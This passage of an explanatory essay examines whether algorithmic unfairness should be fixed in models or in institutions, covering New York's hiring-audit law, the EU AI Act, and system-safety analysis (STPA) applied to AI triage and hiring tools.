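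The test also does little for people whom the police stop by mistake. An innocent resident is no better off because the officer was responding to a camera. Still, Loi and colleagues identify a mistake that advocates of the systemic view can easily make. They may assume that a prediction is unfair to use because injustice helped produce it, but the camera's reports have an unjust history too.

People can blame the system for different reasons. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that arrest records misrepresent who commits crimes. Loi and colleagues accept that violent crime is higher in some neighbourhoods, and cite an estimate that the average rate in Black neighbourhoods is five times that in white ones. The two positions are compatible because Cofone and Khern-am-nuai rely on studies that adjust for neighbourhood conditions, which Loi and colleagues blame. But they call for different remedies,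 since better records would correct the misrepresentation Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe but would confirm the differences in crime that concern Loi and colleagues.

### Who is responsible

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion that "the system" is responsible is open to the objection that if everyone is responsible, no one is. A system cannot apologise, pay compensation or retrain a model. A vendor accused of selling an unfair product might welcome the argument because it shifts the blame to society.

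Young anticipated the problem by separating responsibility from blame. In her view, everyone who takes part in the processes that produce an injustice shares a responsibility to work with others to change those processes, even if they have done nothing wrong. How much each person should do depends partly on their power and how much they benefit. Sandy's new landlord is not guilty of making her homeless, but he has some duty to support reforms that would prevent it.

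Maeve McKeown, another political philosopher, thinks this is too lenient towards the powerful. She divides structural injustice into three kinds, which *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) summarises.

| Kind | What distinguishes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | It results from people acting acceptably and without ill intent | Many small, well-meant choices add up to a harmful pattern |
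| Avoidable | Powerful agents could change the structure but do not | Rich states could end homelessness |
| Deliberate | Powerful agents keep the injustice going for their own gain | Multinational companies threaten to leave a country if it raises garment workers' wages |

McKeown argues that powerful agents are morally responsible for the avoidable and deliberate kinds of structural injustice. On this view, particular governments are accountable for homelessness, which Young treated simply as structural.

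Branford and Kraft apply the idea of structural injustice to AI benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Popular benchmarks over-represent Western and male subjects, which rewards developers for building models with the same bias. No single laboratory created the competition for high scores, and most researchers who take part mean well, but a few rich laboratories have enough influence to change what the field rewards. Branford and Kraft therefore classify the bias as an avoidable structural injustice rather than a pure one, and assign those laboratories a larger share of the responsibility.

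This is a good reply to the objection because it replaces "the system" with a list of agents and what each can change. Each agent can be fully responsible for its own part. The manufacturer of the hospital software, for example, did not create unequal access to health care and could not end it, but it could change the label. Once researchers had shown it the disparity, keeping the old label would have been its own choice. Unequal access is a matter for governments, insurers and hospitals.

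It also means that the origin of a disparity does not determine who should deal with it. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai attribute most of the bias in their regression to the data, yet they want the law to make companies that provide such models bear more of the cost of wrong classifications and show that their data and labels are adequate. A provider that caused little of the disparity may still be in the best position to reduce it.

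McKeown's categories do not settle every case, because they depend on what an agent could realistically do, and the agent will often dispute that. A company in a competitive market may be right that it would lose its customers if it acted alone. Where an injustice is pure, the objection still largely holds, since Young's shared responsibility gives an ordinary participant little idea of how much action is enough.

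Cases can move from one category to another. When several employers unknowingly reject the same suitable applicants, none has done anything it could recognise as wrong. If a regulator then collects their decisions and publishes the pattern, the employers and their vendors know about it and can act, so the exclusion becomes avoidable.

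## The argument for correcting the model

Someone can accept that most disparities begin outside the model and still want to correct the model first, because of everything that contributes to an unfair decision, the model may be the easiest to examine, change, and define in law. These advantages depend on vendors who cooperate and regulators who can do the work.

### Asking a model why

When an employer hires more men than women, a court has to work out why. Managers may lie about their reasons, and psychologists have found that people often do not know their own. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm did the screening. Kleinberg and his coauthor Sendhil Mullainathan had also helped prove that fairness criteria conflict.

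Those who argue for correcting the model mean that an investigator can look for bias by running it as often as she likes, not by reading its code, since in general nobody can tell what a program will do without running it. She can take a rejected applicant's CV, delete a career break, and see whether the score changes. She cannot run the same test on a manager, who would remember the first decision.

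She can also examine how the developers made the model. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the *screener*, which scores applicants, from the *trainer*, which produces the screener from past data. People must specify which outcome the trainer predicts, which facts it uses and which cases it learns from. Their biases can enter through these choices, but each choice can leave a record. The investigator can change one choice at a time and retrain the screener.

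Suppose a CV tool trained on managers' ratings recommends 40% of men and 28% of women. An investigator replaces the ratings with scores for work samples marked anonymously by outsiders, and the gap shrinks from 12 percentage points to 7. She then adds a skills test that the developers had left out, and the gap shrinks to 4. She can attribute 5 points to the ratings and 3 to the missing test, though the split may depend on which change she makes first. Interviews with the managers would be unlikely to provide such estimates. The remaining 4 points may come from differences in the training men and women received before applying, or from a fault she has not found.

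The paper concludes that a model may need information about race to correct for prejudice in its data. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendations for Black students than for equally able white ones. A college's model can correct for this only if it has information about race, because only then can it learn that Black students get better college grades than white students with similar letters. Discrimination law usually tries to keep race out of such decisions to prevent prejudice, so it could also prevent this correction.

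All of this requires access to the model and its history. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to make developers store the training data and every other component, and open them to examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Barcelona's employment agency lacked much of this access. According to *Applied and Filtered*, the vendor gave neither the agency nor the auditor its ranking rules, the weights it put on different signals, or the results of any fairness tests of its own.

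People are also easier to test than the argument suggests, at least in large numbers. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that works for both people and models. It tests for "unjustified" disparities, such as an employer favouring one group over similarly qualified members of another, whether or not anyone intended the disparity or considered group membership. The method requires a good measure of qualifications, which is often hard to obtain, but it does not require managers to explain their decisions. A model's real advantage is that an investigator can then trace the disparity to a particular choice.

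### Changing software and changing people

Mullainathan helped run a well-known study of each kind of bias. In the first, he and the economist Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés under names that sounded either Black or white. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more calls for interviews. The second was the study of the hospital software.

*Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019) compares the work of finding and correcting bias in people and in algorithms. The résumé study took months of faxing before it produced any data, and its result was an average, so it could not identify which firms had discriminated. The hospital study was a statistical exercise, much like running the software on hundreds of thousands of patients to see what it would do. Training people to notice their unconscious biases has a modest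 effect at best, whereas the researchers and the manufacturer soon had a prototype of the software with a better label. The researchers also offered health systems free help building an unbiased version, and many accepted.

The comparison of effort is a little unfair. The employers did not know anyone was studying them, while the hospital researchers had the software's inputs and scores and the patients' medical records, which outsiders seldom get. Testing a secret model from outside might take as long as faxing résumés. The comparison of repairs is more convincing, because a vendor can send one correction to every customer.

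A model update can send a mistake to every customer as quickly as a correction, and a correction may not last. Amsterdam's reweighted model was almost balanced on old records but erred in the other direction on new applications. Somebody therefore has to keep measuring after the repair and care about the results. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people who work on AI software, with projects in many countries. The interviewees understood fairness reasonably well, but their teams frequently put it behind the model's performance, deadlines and missing features. Twenty-six interviews cannot establish how common this is, but they suggest that a fault can stay in a product even when it is easy to fix.

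The benefits of a good model can also be lost when decision-makers ignore its output. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an estimate that New York courts could in principle jail 42% fewer people before trial, with no increase in crime, if they used an algorithm to detain only the riskiest defendants. Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine in ten jail inmates, would gain most. The estimate assumes that courts act on the algorithm's ranking. In Virginia, judges had risk scores for sentencing but often ignored them, and neither incarceration nor reoffending fell.

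### Equally accurate, differently fair

Employers and courts often resist corrections because they expect a fairer model to make more mistakes. In 2024 the computer scientist Emily Black and four co-authors argued in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that developers can often make a model fairer without making it less accurate. They start from a premise that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also cite, that developers can nearly always find several models that predict the same outcome equally well. Researchers call this *model multiplicity*. A developer who stops at the first accurate model may have missed an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity.

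Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and half of each group are suited to it. A developer trains two models. Model A gives a lot of weight to unbroken employment, and Model B gives more weight to a skills test.

| | Model A: men | Model A: women | Model B: men | Model B: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suited and flagged for interview | 45 | 35 | 40 | 40 |
| Suited but not flagged | 5 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
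| Unsuited but flagged | 15 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Unsuited and not flagged | 35 | 45 | 40 | 40 |
| Total flagged | 60 | 40 | 50 | 50 |

Both models classify 160 of the 200 applicants correctly. Both flag 100 people, 80 of whom are suited, so the employer does equally well with either. But Model A flags women at two-thirds the rate of men and misses 30% of the suited women, compared with 10% of the suited men. Model B flags women and men at the same rate and misses 20% of the suited applicants in each group.

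The change harms some of the men, though not the employer. Ten fewer men get an interview under Model B, and five of those ten are suited to the job. Their complaint is weak, because they would have had an interview only if the developer had happened to choose the other model.

Such alternatives already matter in American disparate impact cases, but plaintiffs rarely have the data to find them. Black and her co-authors therefore want companies to be required to make a reasonable search themselves.

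A developer who searches many models for the one with the smallest gap can be misled by chance. Suppose she trains 100 models, all of which would select men at a rate 8 percentage points higher than women. She tests each on a different sample of 400 men and 400 women. With samples of that size, the measured gap will typically be off by 3 or 4 points, and by more in a few cases, so the best-looking of the 100 will probably show almost no gap. If she picks that model, the gap among new applicants will still be 8 points. She should therefore check the chosen model on people she did not use to choose it.

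In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas concluded that no purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory model is adequate, and that the law has to rely on a standard of reasonableness. They also found mathematical and computational limits on the search for such models, but thought these limits fairly weak.

A stricter limit applies when base rates differ. Suppose equal numbers of men and women applied for a job, and 60% of the men and 40% of the women were suited to it. A perfect model would flag 60% and 40%. Any model that had to flag equal shares would be wrong about at least 10% of applicants, however long the developer searched for a better one. Model multiplicity can narrow a gap with little loss of accuracy while a model is still making avoidable mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee equality without such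 a loss. *Retiring Adult*, a study of census data, found that the loss varied widely between American states.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai question whether such losses are real. If arrest records exaggerate how much crime Black people commit, a corrected model may fit the records less well but actual offending better. The apparent loss of accuracy would then come from removing an error. This is a good reason not to treat accuracy on a doubtful label as a measure of social benefit. Showing that this happened with COMPAS is harder because, as they acknowledge, nobody has reliable data on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested.

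### New York City's audit law

A regulator can require a bias test of a particular tool, but it cannot inspect the labour market for bias and order it to improve. New York City tried requiring such tests with Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the law as the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

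In New York City, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test it every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median. The city's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023), confirms that this law does not require an employer to act on a bad result, although other laws still forbid discrimination. The vendor that made the tool is not responsible for the audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules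 also let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm and what other evidence to collect.

The audit can miss what happens to applicants even when the auditor does it correctly. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women take a scored test, and 500 of each score above the median. The ratio is 1.0. But the employer interviews only the top 200, and women's scores cluster around the middle, so those 200 include 140 men and 60 women. The ratio at that cut-off is 0.43, and the law does not require anyone to calculate it. *Applied and Filtered* notes that the law also does not require an assessment of the wider hiring process.

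In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, for up to half an hour each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. *Applied and Filtered* describes the audit figure as 5% of *covered* employers, but nobody knows how many employers the law covers. It applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies with identical software can therefore have different duties. Employers judge for themselves whether the law applies, and an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether a company has broken it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

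They had good reason to say so, because a published disparity could help someone sue, while breaking the audit law carries a fine of at most $1,500 per violation per day.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all, for *Auditing the Audits* (2025). At least one group's ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of them. This is compatible with the earlier study, in which only 9 of 386 ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8, because the 53% is a share of audits and each audit contains many ratios. The earlier reports contained about 30 each. If each ratio independently has a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of all audits with 30 ratios will include at least one.

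The audits also left out many applicants. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and the city does not let auditors guess it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these omissions could change the ratios. Suppose the tool selects 45 of 100 Black applicants, and the highest group's selection rate is 50%, so the ratio is 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not give their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the Black selection rate would be 45/150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27. Assuming the extreme case each time, they found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The share would fall to 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others.

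Some audits may have had little to do with the employer. The rules let employers pool their records with those of other companies using the same tool, without stating how much of the data is their own. A minority of audits used invented "test data", and in one the auditor generated applicants' scores at random.

Mullainathan had called for a well-funded regulator with highly trained auditors, but the department responsible for enforcement was badly equipped. In June 2025 its commissioner told the city council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and had not received many complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

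An audit by the New York State Comptroller that December gave a reason for the lack of complaints. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The state's auditors also found at least 17 possible problems in 32 companies' published audits, in which the department had found only one.

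### Narrow object or weak enforcement?

Critics of purely technical approaches can cite Local Law 144 as proof that auditing a model is not enough, while supporters can reply that nobody enforced the law properly. Each explanation accounts for a different part of the law's failure.

The published audits were so uninformative because the law requires auditors to examine so little. Stricter enforcement would not have made them test the employer's real cut-off or follow applicants through to the hiring decision, because the law requires neither.

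Weak enforcement explains why obvious defects survived. The state's auditors found their 17 possible problems by checking the same documents against the existing rules.

A third cause of the shortage of audits is how the law decides whom it covers. The law covers a tool only if recruiters give its output enough weight, which is a fact about the organisation rather than the software. A sociotechnical researcher would rightly want to know this, but an inspector cannot see it from outside and an employer can easily dispute it. If the law had covered every program that scores or ranks applicants, an inspector would only have had to establish that the employer used one. This part of New York's experience supports the argument that law needs a bounded object. A legislature could use a simple technical test to decide who must investigate and still require the investigation to include what recruiters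 do with the scores.

The city can now better judge how much enforcement matters. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations and has a new commissioner and more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department generally. If many more audits appear, neglect was a large part of the problem. If employers still decide that the law does not apply to them, the definition is probably at fault. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees, which the bias audits do not measure.

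### The European Union's approach

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats hiring software as "high-risk" and sets duties for the *provider*, which develops it, and the *deployer*, which uses it. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but *Applied and Filtered* reports that a simplification package agreed in May 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027.

| | Local Law 144 | EU AI Act, for hiring software |
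|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | The employer or employment agency | The provider and the deployer |
| When it applies to a tool | When the employer gives the output enough weight | When the tool's purpose is to select or assess applicants, with some exceptions |
| Check for bias | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Examination of the data for bias likely to cause illegal discrimination |
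| Who does the check | An independent auditor | Usually the provider |
| Duty to act on bias | None under this law | The provider must take suitable measures to prevent and reduce it |
| In effect from | July 2023 | 2 December 2027 |

The Act still regulates a bounded product, but some of its duties go beyond the model. Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it, and keep monitoring it after they sell it. Deployers must assign competent people to oversee it. A public body such as Barcelona's agency must also assess the likely effects on people's fundamental rights before using the system. The agency's vendor would have to supply instructions that include, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups.

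In other respects the Act is weaker than the New York law. Providers of hiring software can generally certify their own compliance, and employers do not have to publish selection rates. The Act also does not set a fairness criterion or a figure like 0.8, so providers will have to decide which disparities matter, and regulators will have to decide whether to accept their decisions. It avoids New York's mistake of making coverage depend on how much weight an employer gives the output, although a provider can claim an exception for a tool that does only a minor or preparatory task. Systems that profile people, which should include most programs that score CVs, cannot use that exception.

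### Repairing a practice that should end

The best reason to correct a model now may be that institutions reform slowly, and people need jobs and medical care in the meantime. A sick patient whom the old hospital software passed over would have gained nothing from waiting for equal access to health care. Mullainathan claims that better algorithms can make particular decisions fairer, not that they will remove the "deep, structural bias" in American society, which he thinks is no easier to fix than the biases of people.

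Switching off a biased model leaves the decisions to people, who may also be biased. In *Keeping Algorithms Fair*, published in Communications of the ACM, Mullainathan says that a biased algorithm should make us worry even more about how people currently make decisions. Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers whom its own tests had found to be biased.

Critics reply that a repair can do harm by making a bad practice look respectable. If a city should not be predicting crime by neighbourhood at all, certifying the program as fair may only help it survive. This *legitimation* objection applies even when the repair works as intended, and it may be stronger then, because the program's remaining opponents lose their best evidence.

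New York's audits provide some support for this objection. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor claiming that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the published version did not seem to state how many applicants were in each group. Auditors at another company declared that tools had "passed" even when they lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit by that company with a failing result. Critics call this "audit washing". These examples are good evidence that companies use weak audits to reassure people, but the objection depends on companies keeping tools they would otherwise have dropped, and the examples are not evidence of that.

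Technical work can also help end a practice. Amsterdam stopped its pilot largely because the city had measured the results and published evidence that the repair had failed. The caseworkers' old method would probably not have ended this way, since for years nobody had tested it.

In *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020), the computer scientist Rediet Abebe and five co-authors, including Kleinberg, accepted that much technical work takes an unjust status quo for granted, but argued that computing can be useful even to people who want fundamental change. It can be a *diagnostic* that measures a social problem precisely, as the hospital study did. It can be a *formalizer*, because writing a program forces an institution to state its goals, which other people can then object to. It can be a *rebuttal*, when experts show that a task is beyond any technical method. And it can be a *synecdoche*,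 a part that stands for the whole, when a dispute about software draws attention to an older injustice behind it. They also warned of risks, including that focusing on the software can distract people from everything else.

Rebuttal is the most direct answer to the legitimation objection, because it gives technical experts a reason to oppose a system instead of improving it. In 2017 the US immigration enforcement agency wanted software to predict which visa applicants would contribute to society and which might commit crimes or terrorist acts. Fifty-four computer scientists and other experts wrote that no computational method could do this reliably or fairly. If they had offered to equalise the software's error rates instead, they would have been helping to build it. The agency dropped its plan for automated prediction the following year.

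Whether to repair or oppose a system therefore depends on whether the practice would be acceptable if the model worked well. Giving extra care to the sickest patients is clearly acceptable, so correcting the hospital software was worthwhile. The city of Amsterdam thought that a fair and accurate model would justify screening every welfare application, but the Participation Council thought that processing everyone's data was disproportionate, however well the model worked.

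## Accidents in which no component fails

Correcting a model improves its performance, but safety engineers, who study accidents in aircraft, power stations and medical machines, have long argued that better parts are not enough to make a system safe. They distinguish *reliability*, which is how consistently a part does what its designers specified, from *safety*, which is freedom from accidents and other losses. A lift that stops working whenever its door sensor is dirty is unreliable but fairly safe. A very accurate face recognition model is reliable, but its accuracy increases the harm when it is used for mass surveillance.

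American aerospace engineers created the discipline of system safety in the 1950s while building intercontinental missiles, according to MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*. Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, later turned it into a general theory of accidents, and *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) applies that theory to organisations as well as machines. She told the trade magazine Control that more and more accidents happen "even though nothing failed", because the problem lies in the design and how the parts interact.

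*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), a set of MIT teaching slides, gives the example of a spacecraft coming in to land. Its legs unfold and vibrate, and the vibration triggers the touchdown signal. The computer then disables the thrusters as if the craft had landed, and the craft crashes. The legs unfolded, the sensor detected a real movement, and the computer ran as programmed, so all three could have passed separate tests.

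Safety engineers therefore call safety an *emergent property*, meaning that it comes from how the parts of a system interact and cannot be determined by examining any one part. Fairness was also emergent in the case of the two hiring tests that were each fair to women but unfair in combination.

### Leveson's method

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller bases its decisions on a model of the process. Accidents often happen because this model is wrong, as when the lander's computer had the wrong location for the ground.

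Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) turns the theory into a four-step procedure called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Suppose a fictional hospital's emergency department buys a triage tool. Its model reads each patient's age, symptoms, pulse and blood pressure on arrival and recommends an urgency level from 1 (treat now) to 5 (can wait). A nurse makes the final decision.

The analysts first define the *losses* they want to prevent and the *hazards* involved. The main loss is that a patient dies or suffers lasting harm while waiting. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough, such as "a patient in the waiting room needs urgent treatment and no member of staff knows". The analysts define this hazard without referring to the model. They then reverse it to get a *constraint* that the hospital has to enforce: staff must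 find out quickly when a waiting patient's condition becomes urgent.

Next, they draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. The model's advice goes to the nurse, who sets the urgency level and re-checks people in the waiting room. Managers decide how many nurses are on duty and how often they re-check, and the vendor supplies updates. The diagram can also reveal missing feedback. For example, if nobody tells the vendor about patients who collapsed after a low rating, the vendor cannot learn from those cases.

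The third step is to look for *unsafe control actions*. The analysts check every action in the diagram for each of the four ways it can be unsafe. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe action.

| How the action is unsafe | Example | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The nurse does not re-check a patient with a rating of 4 | Managers cut re-checks because the tool did well in tests |
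| Someone takes it when it is dangerous | The nurse lowers a patient's urgency to match the tool | The screen does not show that the tool had no medication list |
| It comes too late or in the wrong order | The nurse raises the urgency after the last bed has gone | The tool gives no rating until it has a blood pressure reading |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The nurse stops watching a patient before a doctor takes over | The software drops patients from the nurse's list once they have a bed |

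In every row, the model may be doing exactly what its developers trained it to do.

The first row shows how a good result in a model test can mislead a hospital. Suppose that nurses working alone rate 100 of every 1,000 urgent patients too low, but re-check everyone and find 80 of those 100 in time. With the tool, they rate only 50 too low. This reassures managers, who cut back on re-checks for patients with low ratings, and the remaining checks find only 20 of the 50.

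| | Nurses alone | Nurses with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rated too low on arrival | 100 | 50 |
| Found at a re-check | 80 | 20 |
| Not found in time | 20 | 30 |

A test of the ratings would show that the tool halved the errors, but 50% more patients come to harm. To bring harm back down to its previous level, the hospital would need re-checks that find at least 60% of the wrongly rated patients. A much better model could also solve the problem. If it missed only 10 urgent patients, even the reduced checks would leave only 6 unfound. Improving the model is therefore a safety measure, but nobody can tell whether it is enough without knowing what share of wrongly rated patients the re-checks find.

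### Lessons from older disasters

*Unsafe at any AUC*, in which Kroll and colleagues traced the hospital software's disparity to unequal health care, also compares AI companies with the organisations behind several famous disasters. The title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on a car industry that blamed crashes on drivers and roads. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model separates two kinds of case. The article draws six lessons from the comparison: organisations underestimate risks, reward the wrong behaviour, work in a permanent rush, discourage bad news, assume that a system is safe if its parts are, and leave operators to take the blame.

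The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. A few engineers had repeatedly warned against launching below the temperatures for which the rockets were designed, but under pressure, NASA and its contractor went ahead with the launch. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described the underlying habit as the "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a fault as normal because it has not yet caused visible harm.

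The Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine, caused several deaths and injuries in the 1980s. Operators and regulators were so confident in its design that they discounted the early incidents. Boeing told regulators that a new flight control subsystem in the 737 MAX had already performed well in a military tanker. The MAX version differed in important ways, and the company did not tell pilots about the differences. Fatal crashes followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for more than a year. Boeing's argument to regulators is an example of what Selbst and his co-authors call the portability trap.

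These cases clearly show organisations mishandling risk, but they are poor examples of accidents in which nothing fails. Challenger's seal failed, the Therac-25's software contained errors, and a faulty sensor on the 737 MAX fed false readings to the new subsystem. The lander is a better example. Kroll and colleagues also study only organisations that had disasters or serious trouble. They believe that rushing work and discouraging bad news are widespread in the technology industry, which would mean that many companies with these habits have so far avoided catastrophe. To learn how much the habits add to the risk, researchers would need to compare similar organisations with and without them, as the Durham coal study compared two ways of staffing a longwall.

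The article's main criticism is that most work on AI safety improves components. Kroll and colleagues count *alignment* (training a model to behave as its developers intend), benchmarks, and *red teaming* (trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour) as work of this kind. They accept that it is necessary but deny that it can show a system is safe. The triage example supports them on that point, though other researchers dispute the broader claim that safety is never a property of a model.

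They also refuse to discuss disasters caused by hypothetical future AI, because they think such discussion distracts from present harms. Leveson's method does not require this, and other researchers have begun to apply the method to the risk of people losing control of advanced AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) observes that each AI in a system may operate exactly as trained and still lead to hazards. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the constraint that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. A company could violate this constraint by putting a more capable model behind unchanged safeguards.

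Kroll and colleagues point to "site reliability engineering", the discipline that keeps large internet services running, as evidence that software companies can manage risk across a whole organisation. Its central tool is the *error budget*. If a company aims to keep a service available 99.9% of the time, it can tolerate about 43 minutes of outage in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up that allowance, engineers can delay new features, because managers agreed to the rule in advance. This is encouraging, but a company loses its own customers when it has an outage, whereas an unsafe or unfair decision often harms someone else. Kroll and colleagues accept that in such cases the pressure may have to come from regulators.

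### Crashes and a cancer adviser

In 2016 Dario Amodei and five co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential list of ways a machine-learning system could cause accidents. They defined an accident as harm that a system's designers did not expect, and sorted the problems by where in the technical design process they arose. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of these problems with real cases.

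One of the three is *safe exploration*, or how to keep a system from doing damage while it learns. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had not identified her as a pedestrian, and its operator was looking at a phone. As a safeguard against inattention, Uber's managers could review recordings of operators, but they rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

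A Tesla on Autopilot had crashed fatally in Florida two years earlier, after failing to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have taken over at any moment. The NTSB found that he relied too much on the automation, and that monitoring his contact with the steering wheel was a poor way to check that he was paying attention.

Raji and Dobbe conclude that both safeguards worked technically but that people did not engage with them. They add that the driving software was in effect being tested in public, so mistakes were to be expected. That makes the safeguards more important, but the software's mistakes still matter because better perception would have prevented either crash. An alert driver might have prevented them too.

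Prosecutors charged Uber's operator with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues call someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", a term from the anthropologist Madeleine Elish. The operator absorbs blame that would otherwise reach the company, just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. People who only supervise a machine tend to become complacent and lose track of what is happening, so a design that depends on their constant attention has a foreseeable weakness.

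The second problem, *negative side effects*, usually means harm that nobody intended. Raji and Dobbe object that companies sometimes know about the harm and accept it. Their example is a lawsuit over the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations. The contest exposed customers' private viewing records. Defining accidents by what designers expected would exclude such cases.

The third is *scalable oversight*, the difficulty of supervising a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or money. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson meant to recommend treatments. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so Watson was trained on guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help. No doctor trusted it enough to use it on real patients before the project ended. Raji and Dobbe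 also describe a cancer drug that regulators approved in 2018 based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors rewrote their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. The drug illustrates the weakness well, but it can't explain the failure in Houston, which had happened by 2017.

Raji and Dobbe's short workshop paper covers a few selected cases, so it cannot establish how often accidents have organisational causes. But it shows that a list of technical problems can describe an accident correctly and still omit what investigators considered its main cause.

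### What evaluators measure

If safety depends on the whole system, evaluators should test more than the model. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind report, proposes three layers of evaluation, each adding more context. Its example is misinformation, but the scheme also applies to the triage tool.

| Layer | Misinformation from a chatbot | The triage tool |
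|---|---|---|
| Capability | How often does it produce false statements? | How often does it rate an urgent patient too low? |
| Human interaction | Do the people who read them believe them? | Do nurses notice and correct a low rating? |
| Systemic impact | Does the public lose trust in shared sources of information? | Do managers cut re-checks or staff? |

Evaluators can work on all three layers at once. The third is the hardest in practice, because many effects on a hospital or a society appear only after people have started using the product. Until then, evaluators must rely on forecasts or experience with similar technology. Weidinger and colleagues collected the evaluations of generative AI they knew of in October 2023. Most were at the capability layer, and about three-quarters tested only text.

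Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) found a similar concentration in a larger review of AI ethics research, *Measuring What Matters*. They extracted 791 measures from 257 papers on principles such as fairness, privacy and trust. Of these measures, 57.3% assessed the model, 42.6% its output, 25.4% how users interacted with the output, and 16.2% the data. A measure could count in more than one category. Among the 367 fairness measures, 87.5% assessed the model or its output.

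Only 26.9% of the measures had an explicit criterion for a good or bad result. A hazard analysis needs such criteria to determine when a measurement means that the system has entered a dangerous state. Rismani and colleagues also found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to harm that users later experienced. A developer who halves a bias score therefore has little evidence about how much harm that prevents.

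The review probably understates how much researchers study whole systems. It covered measures in computing publications and left out broader, mostly qualitative assessments of a system's impact, which are more likely to examine institutions. Its main search also ended in August 2023, before much of the current work on general-purpose models. The review is therefore better evidence of which measurements computer scientists had available than of everything evaluators do today.

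### Unfairness as a hazard

Analysts can use the same style of analysis to look for unfairness. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) adapts Preliminary Hazard Analysis, an older and simpler technique than Leveson's. Analysts map a process, look for points where it could treat people unfairly, rate how serious and how likely each problem is, and propose changes.

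Broccia and colleagues tried this on hiring at a European machinery manufacturer with about 2,000 staff and a Swiss university school with about 150. They found 15 fairness hazards at the manufacturer, affecting about 27% of the steps in its process, and 14 at the school, affecting about 17%.

Only four of the 29 hazards concern AI. One is that candidates may have an advantage if they prepare for an interview using the same language model that the school uses to write its questions. The other 25 are mostly old problems, such as managers writing a job description around a favourite candidate, tired reviewers judging the last applications differently, and senior members dominating a selection committee. An audit of a CV model would not detect any of the hazards described here.

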